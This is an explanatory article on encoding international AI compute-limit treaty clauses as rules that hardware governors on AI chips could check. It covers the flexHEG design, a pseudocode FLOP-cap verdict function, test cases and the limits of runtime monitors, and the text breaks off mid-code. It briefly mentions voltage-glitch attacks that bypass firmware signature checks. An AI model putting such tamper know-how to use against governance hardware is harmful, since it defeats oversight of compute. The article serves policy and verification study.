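# Turning treaty limits into rules that AI chips can check

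## What would it mean to put a treaty limit into an AI chip?

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would cap the computing power that a state or company may use to build a model. Some would also use the hardware to check compliance. A small secure processor beside each AI chip would store the limit as a program, measure the chip's work against it, and either report the result or stop the chip. No such treaty is known to be in force, and the hardware exists mainly as designs, which engineers and policy researchers have worked out in some detail.

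An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the large matrix calculations that current AI models depend on. Engineers measure its work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, and its speed in FLOP per second. A model needs computation in two phases. In training, thousands of chips may work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. In inference, the finished model answers requests. The best-known compute thresholds concern training, because a single FLOP total can describe a whole training run.

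The quantities are very large. The European Union's AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as Ansari recounts in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an engineering survey from the University of Chester. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, asked cloud providers to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours.

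Treaty designers favour compute over data or algorithms because, as Ansari puts it, compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large training run is detectable because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips because few firms can make them. FLOP can be counted, although the count is only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

However, power consumption measured from outside a data centre is not enough on its own to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Classifiers that also use network and memory data have recognised training with 95% accuracy, but in cooperative cloud environments. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the workload. Inspectors inside the data centre would see more, including commercial and military secrets. A neutral inspector who reported only whether the operator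 had complied would protect those secrets, but it is hard to think of one that all the major powers would trust.

### The flexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would use a device in place of that missing inspector. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, came up with the original concept. He developed it with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann in an August 2024 interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie et al., 2024). A three-part report commissioned by ARIA followed in April 2025. Its overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025), widened the definition, partly because the original had feasibility problems. The other two parts cover the engineering and the uses in governance.

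The design has two main components, a governor and a secure enclosure. The governor, which the 2025 papers call the guarantee processor, is a general-purpose processor, ideally of open-source design, that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the governor, which can encrypt, sign or block them. The enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the governor. If someone tries to open it, a detection circuit wipes the secret keys inside, including the private key the device uses to sign its statements. The circuit can also disable the chip permanently, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the governor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

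What the governor does depends on its firmware, the low-level code that runs directly on a device. Two existing techniques protect firmware. Secure boot checks its cryptographic signature before running it, and rollback protection refuses versions older than the one recorded in the device's secure memory. Neither is perfect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack that disturbs the chip's voltage during the signature check so that unauthorised code passes.

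Secure boot protects the device but gives outsiders no information about it. The design therefore also needs remote attestation, in which the device signs a statement of which firmware and rules it is running. A foreign government that trusts the signing key and has read the published source code can then connect the statement to known behaviour without visiting the site.

Governors on many chips can also exchange authenticated messages and combine their records into one claim, such as that a given model took fewer than X FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. Counting FLOP correctly across thousands of chips is itself a hard problem. Under the 2024 report's proposal, no device would send information out unless its owner had permitted and reviewed it, and it should be feasible to run the chips with no outside network connection.

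### Reporting and refusing

The same hardware could serve two purposes with very different political weight. One is verification, in which the chip's owner requests a signed claim from the governor about past or present work and passes it to whoever wants it. A state could use such a claim to show that no model above some threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of chips. The claim covers only those chips, so the other side can rely on it only as far as it is confident that there are no undeclared chips elsewhere.

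To enforce a limit, the chip's governor blocks work that breaks its ruleset, the rules and numerical parameters currently in effect. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows a training run above a certain size only if the model includes particular safety features. Another rule would require several states to approve any large new run.

The 2024 report presented automatic compliance as a central benefit, and in its design tampering would always destroy the chip. In the 2025 overview, verification is the base, and the enforced ruleset and self-destruction are optional.

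The two uses also need different kinds of enclosure. According to Petrie and Aarne, verification needs only tamper-evidence, meaning that nobody could interfere with a large number of devices without detection. This deters a state that wants to cheat in secret but does little against one that has decided to break the agreement openly. A guarantee about future use therefore needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys.

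Ansari holds that governance hardware should make tampering evident, with assurance comparable to what the International Atomic Energy Agency gives on nuclear material, rather than make tampering impossible. If engineers can deliver no more than that against a determined state, chips could support a treaty by reporting, but a promise that they will refuse prohibited computations in future would be much weaker.

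Enforcement also gives power to whoever controls the ruleset. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governors might need a firmware update about every three months and block the chip without one. This would keep security fixes and rules current, but other states could then shut down a state's data centres by withholding an update, or let them run only under rules that the state dislikes. The 2024 report offers two safeguards, which can be combined. Governors could accept an update only when a quorum (at least k of n named parties) has signed it, and every chip could permanently allow a return to a simple baseline ruleset, such as one that only limits the number of connected chips.

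### From treaty text to signed update

If a group of states agreed on a limit, a working system would need at least four layers. The flexHEG papers are most specific about the lowest-level mechanisms, and the 2024 report deliberately postpones deciding which rules to adopt. An invented example shows how the layers fit together.

Diplomats might negotiate a treaty that says "no party shall permit the training of a model above the agreed compute limit without the consent of the others," which each country would then approve through its national procedures. Nobody could program a chip from that sentence, because it doesn't give a number for the limit or define training.

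A technical annex would supply those. It might set the limit at 10^26 FLOP, list the chips it applies to, and settle whether later adjustments to a finished model count towards the total. Specialists would write it, and the parties might agree on a quicker process for amending it than for amending the treaty.

The ruleset is the annex written as code that measures and compares, together with parameters such as the 10^26 threshold. It must resolve ambiguities that negotiators could accept, because the governor has to return a result for every workload, even if that result is "undetermined".

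The signed update carries a ruleset to the chips, along with the cryptographic signatures that authorise it. The governor checks the signatures, but it has no access to the treaty, so it cannot check whether the ruleset matches the annex.

Because of that last point, the limit the chips apply can differ from the one in the annex. If the approvers signed an update that set the limit at 10^25 and left the annex unchanged, every updated chip would apply the lower figure. Petrie and Aarne also allow for updates that alter the conditions for accepting later updates, so a signed update could change who has authority over the chips as well as what the chips permit.

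### How much of this exists

Parts of the system already exist. Secure boot is established, and chip makers sell confidential computing, which encrypts data while a processor works on it. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters for FLOP, memory access and network traffic, but they are a poor basis for a treaty because engineers built them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them.

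The complete flexHEG device is still a design. An effort alongside the 2024 report aimed to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, with the AI processor making up most of the cost. The proof of concept was meant to give other researchers a starting point, not to meet the full security requirements.

Ansari's survey sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by function (monitoring, verification, or enforcement) and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The easiest mechanisms to deploy depend on cooperation. Cloud providers' billing records and coarse electricity monitoring are usable now. On-chip metering of FLOP requires research and development, meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. Cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into hardware, which a treaty between rivals would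 need most, are also among the least mature. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so the mechanisms could be somewhat more mature than rated if chip companies have made unpublished progress.

Time is the other constraint. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a governor built into the chip itself would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer begins active work. They allow 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to change all the leading designs, which they call a rough estimate, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make the old one useless at the frontier, a figure from the research institute Epoch AI. If work began in December 2026, their estimate would put the end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

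The displacement figure also assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slows, old chips without governors stay useful for longer. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for deployment, but Aarne is an author of both estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

It would be faster for engineers to retrofit a governor to existing chips, perhaps by replacing the card that connects each chip to the network, or for manufacturers to issue new firmware. But an attacker could more easily separate a retrofitted part from the chip, and firmware has to rely on whatever hardware security the chip already has.

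The approach is feasible because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and that concentration may not last. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* (December 2026). A governor in American-designed chips would not cover those chips.

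### The diplomatic position in December 2026

China and the United States, the two states whose agreement would matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but not about compute limits. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

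At the end of President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The two published versions of this three-sentence understanding differ slightly. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue that would next meet by November, while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet in November.

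The two governments set the November exchange for the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, but no published account of the meeting or its results was known by 4 December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said beforehand that the exchange aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the alert channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims is a limit on compute. As of 17 November, public statements did not make clear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

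Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. VOA also reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes an early treaty on compute look unlikely.

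No international agreement in force is known to limit the computation that a state or company may spend on a model. Ansari describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. The closest legal equivalent is the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it only triggers duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting, and developers who fulfil them may train models of any size. It also relies on figures that developers report themselves. American export controls do restrict compute, but the United States imposes them unilaterally and China objects to them. They govern who may buy or rent advanced chips and do not limit the size of a training run.

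## How is a treaty clause turned into a rule a chip can evaluate?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has published a draft treaty with enough numbers and definitions to try turning its clauses into rules for chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop everyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and they describe their numerical limits as best guesses.

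The central prohibition comes close to "no Party shall train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP". Each party would also agree not to permit such training within its jurisdiction. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training of a model after its main training phase. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval. Leading developers already exceed the main limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

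A programmer has to settle three questions before the governor can check compliance, all of which diplomats can leave open when they agree on that sentence. They are what counts as a FLOP, where one training run ends and the next begins, and what should happen when the total is uncertain.

### Which operations count

AI chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths. A 32-bit number is more precise than a 16-bit or 8-bit one, but a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and developers often train with them. Scher and colleagues would count the operations in whatever format the developer used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation, so a developer can't do more operations under the limit by using shorter numbers.

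The draft gives no conversion rate. A programmer could scale by length, as the draft does when it measures chip speed, so that a 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit operations and an 8-bit operation equals half of one. The score would then depend on whether the program picks the higher figure for the whole run or for each operation. Take a run with 4×10^23 operations in 32-bit format and 4×10^23 in 8-bit. The 16-bit equivalent is 8×10^23 plus 2×10^23, or exactly 10^24, and the plain total is 8×10^23. If the program compares the two totals at the end, the run scores 10^24 and does not exceed the limit. If the program takes the higher figure for each operation, the 8-bit half counts in full, the score is 1.2×10^24, and the treaty forbids the run.

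Other drafts use other units. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023, defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Under MIRI's counting rule, a run of 3×10^24 8-bit operations would be three times a limit of 10^24. Converting the run to 32-bit operations in proportion to bit length would give 7.5×10^23, which is under the limit. On a literal reading of the 32-bit definition, none of its operations would count.

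### Where a training run begins and ends

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including its weights. The definition explicitly includes fine-tuning (adapting a trained model to a particular use) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). Proposals for compute thresholds differ on whether to count only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase, or also post-training and even the computation used to run the finished model (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

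Generating synthetic data, which is training examples written by an existing model, seems to fall outside the definition because it changes no parameters. The computation it uses would therefore not count, however large it was. The draft covers data generation separately, as one of the methods that need approval in runs above 10^22 FLOP. If a programmer added the computation for data generation to the FLOP total, the chips would apply a stricter limit than the draft sets.

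The definition does not mention failed runs. A developer might spend 7×10^23 FLOP, discover a fault, discard the model and start again with another 7×10^23. Each attempt is under the limit, and only the second contributes to the finished model. Counting both towards the limit would penalise an honest mistake. But if the program ignores failed attempts, it needs a way to tell a discarded model from one the developer has secretly kept and will continue training.

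Interruptions cause a similar problem. If a developer trains a new model for 6×10^23 FLOP, saves it, and continues a month later for another 6×10^23, the program could count this as one prohibited run of 1.2×10^24 FLOP or as two permitted runs. It could also classify the second part as post-training, which would put it at six times the lower limit. Repeated small additions raise the same question. Ten post-training runs of 9×10^22 FLOP would each be legal, although together they add 9×10^23.

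The draft's text and its authors' commentary also disagree about which post-training runs the limit of 10^23 FLOP covers. According to the commentary, the limit is meant for models trained before the agreement took effect, because many of those are already public and nobody can recall them. But the text defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, including that of a new model. A developer who trained a new model with 5×10^23 FLOP and then fine-tuned it with 2×10^23 would therefore break the treaty as written, even though the total is well below 10^24 and the limit's stated purpose doesn't cover new models.

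### What the governor measures

Even with perfect definitions, the governor needs a quantity it can measure. It could count the operations the chip performs, but as Ansari's ratings showed, on-chip metering of FLOP has no working prototype. Multiplying the chip's maximum speed by its running time would be simpler, but this overstates the total because chips rarely work at full speed. At 50% utilisation, a run of 6×10^23 FLOP would register as 1.2×10^24, and the governor would stop a run that the treaty allows.

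Another stand-in is the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. They calculate that 16 H100s, working in 8-bit format at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. In their draft, this rule supplements the limit on training. A treaty could use cluster size alone, since a governor can check how many chips it is connected to without keeping a record of past work. The protection would then depend on how long a cluster under the cap takes to finish a large training run. With a cap of 160 H100s, the two years would shrink to about 73 days.

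The draft also allows inspectors to limit the bandwidth between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much more communication between chips than inference does, so chips with slow connections could run models but hardly train them. The limit is easy to check, but it works only as long as training needs fast connections. For that reason, the draft restricts research into training methods that would work across scattered sites.

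### The clause as a program

Once those choices are made, the rule is short. The version below is invented but uses the draft's limits. It counts operations performed, treats a resumed run as part of the original, and applies the lower limit to all post-training. It assumes the count could be wrong by 5% in either direction.

```
function verdict(run):
    if has_valid_permit(run):
        return COMPLIANT

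    kind = classify(run)        # TRAINING, OTHER or UNKNOWN
    if kind == OTHER:
        return COMPLIANT

    if run.is_post_training:
        limit = 1.0e23
    else:
        limit = 1.0e24

    low  = 0.95 * flop_count(run)
    high = 1.05 * flop_count(run)

    if high <= limit:
        return COMPLIANT
    if low > limit and kind == TRAINING:
        return NOT_COMPLIANT
    return CANNOT_TELL
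```

The permit in the first lines represents the draft's exceptions. The draft's technical secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, could authorise larger runs for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The governor cannot identify medical research, but it can check the signature on a run's permit.

The program omits the treaty's word "Party". The treaty binds states, while the program applies to whatever runs on the chip, including work for a foreign customer who rents it over the internet. The drafters probably wanted this, since they expect monitoring to cover such customers, but it changes whom the rule affects.

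The 5% margin is also a policy choice. With this margin, a new model with a measured total between about 9.5×10^23 and 1.05×10^24 FLOP gets the verdict "cannot tell". The programmer could remove this range by comparing only the low estimate with the limit, which would favour the developer, or only the high estimate, which would favour the other states. The prohibition does not specify which estimate to use.

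A separate table has to specify what the chip does with each verdict. For "cannot tell", the draft offers some guidance: when the technical body concludes that its verification methods cannot give enough assurance, operators must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must check that it stays off. The drafters had in mind a considered judgement about verification methods, though, and a governor that applied this rule automatically to every doubtful job would be reacting to one workload at a time. A classifier that was right 95% of the time, the accuracy reported in cooperative settings, would misjudge 50 of every 1,000 jobs. If a data centre's lawful jobs were stopped at close to that rate, its operator would press for a looser rule, perhaps one that lets a job continue while an inspector looks into it. A state that fears a sudden dash for superintelligence would prefer the chip to stop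 the job before an inspector investigates.

### Test cases

Programmers usually test a rule on examples whose correct answers they know in advance. For a treaty, the parties have to negotiate those answers first.

| Test case | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 9.0×10^23 FLOP | Compliant | Nothing further: the high estimate is still under the limit |
| New model, 9.8×10^23 FLOP | Cannot tell | The size of the error margin |
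| New model, two sessions of 6×10^23 FLOP with a pause between them | Not compliant, or compliant if each session is a new run | Where a run ends |
| Two attempts of 7×10^23 FLOP, the first discarded | Compliant, or not compliant if failed attempts add up | Whether failures count |
| New model of 5×10^23 FLOP, then 2×10^23 of fine-tuning | Not compliant, or compliant if the lower limit covers only older models | Text or stated purpose |
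| A search for the best training settings that trains 200 trial models with 10^22 FLOP each | Not compliant, or compliant if each trial model counts separately | Whether the search is one run |
| Climate simulation, 2×10^24 FLOP, which the classifier cannot identify | Cannot tell | What the classifier can recognise |

In four of the seven cases, defensible readings of the draft give different verdicts. Negotiators could settle such points by agreeing on the test cases and annexing them to the treaty. Most diplomats would find this easier than reading code, and each state's engineers could then test any proposed ruleset against the cases.

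### How differently people code the same rule

Experiments suggest that programmers working without such agreed examples would write very different programs. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti studied a much simpler law, the speed limit, in a paper presented at a Stanford conference in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which researchers used a sensor to record a car's speed over an hour-long commute. They asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would compare the data with the speed limits and issue mock tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Although the speed and the limit were both plain numbers, the programmers differed over matters that the law had left to police officers, such as whether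 a series of readings above the limit was one offence or many, and whether to ignore small excesses. On hilly roads the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to the legal speed.

Deciding when one speeding offence ends is much like deciding when one training run ends. However, the programmers had no legal training, and lawyers might have agreed with one another more than they did.

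Over two weeks in late 2020, three research assistants with legal training converted sections of Australia's Copyright Act into Defeasible Deontic Logic, a formal language of if-then rules for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, in which one rule can override another (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, *Encoding legislation*, 2023). In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, including those for research and for parody, and their encodings were on average only 4.27% similar.

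At the start of the second week, the participants met for two hours and agreed on key terms for their code. They then worked alone again on different sections of the Act, and the average similarity rose to 57.64%. The researchers conclude that agreeing on terms and checking code against shared conventions, partly with automated tools, made the encodings much more alike. The experiment was small, and because the participants encoded different text each week, some of the rise may have come from practice or from easier sections. It is still plausible that agreeing on terms helped, which suggests negotiating a treaty's definitions before anyone writes the program.

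Similar programs can still be wrong. Witt and colleagues treat checking the code against how courts interpret the law as a separate task, and they found that some difficulties, such as facts that are uncertain until a case arises, cannot be resolved in advance. Australia's automated "robodebt" system, which matched welfare records to find overpayments, contained legal errors and raised hundreds of thousands of false debts. The government settled the resulting class action for more than A$1.8 billion.

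It helps if legislators write rules with a computer in mind, but the rules can still be ambiguous. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a road transport regulation that authorities can enforce automatically using tachographs, which record drivers' hours. The regulation was ambiguous, although rules enforced this way should not be.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the best historical guide to numerical treaty limits that lack an agreed way of measuring. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. That number was a quick political compromise. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the proposal to 150 because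 the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Seismologists could have monitored compliance with any of these three limits.

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), as published by the Federation of American Scientists, states its limit in one sentence. For verification it refers only to each side's "national technical means", such as its own seismic stations, and does not specify how to calculate the size of an explosion. A separate protocol provided for an exchange of test data, but only once the treaty was ratified, which happened in 1990. Both governments said they were observing the limit in the meantime.

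American analysts therefore had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from a distance. They measured the strength of the seismic waves and converted it using the formula

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

where *M* is the magnitude, *q* is the explosive yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants from past tests. Most of those tests had taken place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The same explosion in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet site, produced a stronger signal, so the formula needed a correction. Analysts had known this since the 1960s, when an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska came out as 300 kilotons on the Nevada formula.

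The size of the correction was also a policy choice. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific panel accepted the need for a correction but recommended only about half the value the data supported, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This made explosions near the limit more likely to look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and van der Vink and Paine attribute these charges to the low correction. With the best estimate, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but all were within the scatter expected if none had exceeded the limit. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the article supports a complete test ban. But the US Congress's technology office also concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as the on-site technique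 the Reagan administration preferred.

American officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a test of exactly 150 kilotons would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a governor's FLOP count were that uncertain, "cannot tell" would cover measured totals from 5×10^23 to 2×10^24. By the article's calculation, combining two independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, would narrow the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three would narrow it to 1.5. A treaty on compute could similarly compare the chip's own count with the data centre's electricity use. Engineers could also run workloads of known size on each type of chip and correct its counter, much as an exchange of known yields would have calibrated the Soviet test sites.

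In a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, the on-site American method measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation, while Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. The US State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. The treaty also allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, a provision known as the "whoops" clause. The verification protocol that made ratification possible used both methods, with seismic monitoring for every test planned above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

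MIRI's training article has no equivalent of the whoops clause. A governor could apply part of one by permitting, say, two runs a year that exceed the limit by less than 5%, and recording each of them. It could not determine whether the excess was unintentional.

### Clauses that do not translate

Purpose and intention are the most obvious things a governor cannot measure, but many clauses that don't mention them also depend on judgement. The table sorts typical provisions of the MIRI draft.

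| Provision | What a governor could check | What people would decide |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^24 FLOP | The count against the limit | What counts as a run and as a FLOP |
| No unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Speed, memory and bandwidth of the chips connected to it | Whether there are other chips nearby |
| Limits on bandwidth, speed or number format | The setting itself | The values |
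| Emergency changes to a limit, which lapse after 30 days unless approved | The date, if it has a reliable clock | Whether to approve |
| Runs above 10^22 FLOP need consent from American and Chinese inspectors | Two valid signatures | Whether to consent |
| Such runs may use only approved training methods | Whether the code is identical to what inspectors approved | Whether the methods are on the list |
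| Exceptions for activities deemed safe | A signed permit | Whether the activity is safe |
| No research that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI | Nothing | Everything |
| No activity that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) | Nothing | Everything |

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a training run for that. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict them before training, so they use a FLOP limit instead. Some clauses that a chip can check may still be awkward to write in the restricted languages that engineers would probably use.

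Signatures let the chip handle clauses that depend on judgement, such as the medical exception. A person who judges a project safe signs a permit, and the governor checks only the signature. The rule on the chip is then exact, but whoever holds the signing key decides what "safe" means.

A treaty can also avoid the problem by setting a limit that applies whatever the purpose. The 1974 test ban applied to weapons and exempted peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Soviet Union used for work such as excavation. Outsiders would have found it hard to tell the two apart, so a state could have tested a large weapon and called it engineering. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union closed the gap with a second treaty that set the same 150-kiloton limit for any single peaceful explosion, so inspectors no longer had to establish the purpose of a single explosion. A compute treaty that banned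 only training "for military purposes" would face the same difficulty, since the same model can write software for a hospital or an air force. A uniform limit on all training would avoid it.

Scher and colleagues go further and treat the number as evidence of intent. Under their draft, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development over the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer wanted. But this also makes the details of the count matter much more legally, because the draft allows enforcement to escalate beyond sanctions to disrupting a project. A developer whose run was over the limit only because the program included a failed attempt in the total would face the same assumption as one who was trying to build a superintelligence.

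## What can a policy language express, and what can it not?

The program for the MIRI clause was written like ordinary code, which can calculate almost anything but can go wrong in many ways. Engineers who need to trust a rule often prefer a policy language, a restricted programming language for rules that a machine evaluates. Cloud companies use such languages to decide which users may open which files. A suspicious state could examine a ruleset more easily in a restricted language, but some treaty clauses would be awkward or impossible to write in it. A device that only watches a computation and stops it cannot enforce certain other clauses, whatever language the rules are written in.

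### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. A governor that blocks prohibited work is one such mechanism. It has information about what the program has done and is about to do, but not about what the program would do later or would have done with different data.

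Schneider showed that such a monitor can only enforce rules that meet three conditions. The monitor must be able to judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it. And every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call rules like this safety properties, meaning that some bad event never happens. (The term has nothing to do with AI safety.)

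A FLOP cap is a safety property. The bad event is the step that takes the total past 10^24, and nothing the developer does afterwards can bring the total down. A governor with an accurate count can therefore stop the run just before that step.

A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens. Suppose a treaty requires each party to report every completed training run but sets no deadline. A party that has reported nothing for a year could still report tomorrow, so no record, however long, proves a breach. The governor therefore never has a point at which it should stop the chip.

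Negotiators would probably add a deadline, such as 30 days. The clause then becomes a safety property, because the bad event is the 30th day ending without a report. The governor still can't enforce it, since it can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) formalizes this by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In the paper's example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units, because the event that breaks this rule is a clock tick, which the monitor can only observe.

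Treaty drafters could get around this by tying the duty to something the governor controls, with a rule such as "no chip shall start a new training run while a report is more than 30 days overdue." The rule doesn't produce the report, but it penalizes withholding it.

Alternatively, the governor could send the report itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) turns clauses of the European Union's data protection law into rules for software, with an enforcer that can cause actions as well as prevent them. For example, it could delete personal data on time if the system lets it. Under the 2024 flexHEG proposal, however, the governor could not force a report, because no device would send information out without its owner's permission.

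A governor could keep every run from exceeding 10^24 FLOP by blocking all jobs, including lawful ones. Hublet and colleagues therefore also define a stricter standard, transparent enforcement, under which the enforcer intervenes only when the rule would otherwise be broken. A state that submitted its data centres to a governor would want this standard to protect its lawful work.

### Rules about secrets

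A treaty would probably also protect the parties' secrets, with a clause such as "verification shall disclose nothing about a model except whether its training complied". *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why a monitor cannot check such a rule from a single run. Suppose a governor returns "compliant" after two seconds for a small model and after five seconds for a large one. Each response looks harmless by itself, but an observer who knows the pattern can infer the model's size from the delay. To find the leak, an engineer has to compare what the governor did with what it would have done for a different model.

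The same problem affects statistical promises. A clause such as "governors shall wrongly stop fewer than one lawful job in 1,000" applies to the jobs as a group, so no single job can satisfy or break it.

In practice, engineers enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check on a single run. For example, every governor might send one fixed-length message at midnight that contains only the verdict. An observer then learns nothing from the message's timing or size, but the answer takes longer to arrive.

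### Judging a program before it runs

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, limits how well a checker can inspect programs in advance and refuse those that would break the treaty. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide whether every possible program has it.

A job might carry out a long calculation and begin a training run of 10^25 FLOP only if the calculation finishes. To decide whether this job would break the cap, a checker has to decide whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

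Useful checkers are still possible under the theorem, since a checker can handle many programs correctly if it is allowed to return "cannot tell" for the rest. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory, which no data centre has, but checking every possible state of a real machine would take far too long. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how much these limits matter for work on AI chips.

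One proposal is for the governor to record the operations the chip performs, so that it never has to predict which branch a program will take. In the example, either the calculation never finishes and the record contains no training, or the training begins and the governor stops it at the cap.

This solves only part of the problem. The record would show which matrices the chip multiplied, but someone still has to define which patterns of multiplication count as training. The record also comes too late for a rule meant to prevent the first step. The governor can enforce a FLOP limit by stopping the run at the cap, but to enforce a ban on a particular training method, it would need to recognise the method before much of the run was complete.

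### One cap in two languages

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language that Amazon Web Services uses to decide who may do what in its products. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids always overrides one that permits. The language has no general loops and cannot change stored data, so every evaluation finishes, and the same facts always give the same result.

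The example below is invented. Before each block of training work, the governor sends Cedar a request with the total compute the run would reach after that block. The total is in petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) because Cedar's integers stop at about 9.2×10^18, too small to hold the cap of 10^24 FLOP. In petaFLOP, the cap is 10^9. The policy multiplies the total by 105 and the cap by 100 to allow for a 5% counting error.

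```
permit(
    principal,
    action == Action::"ContinueTraining",
    resource
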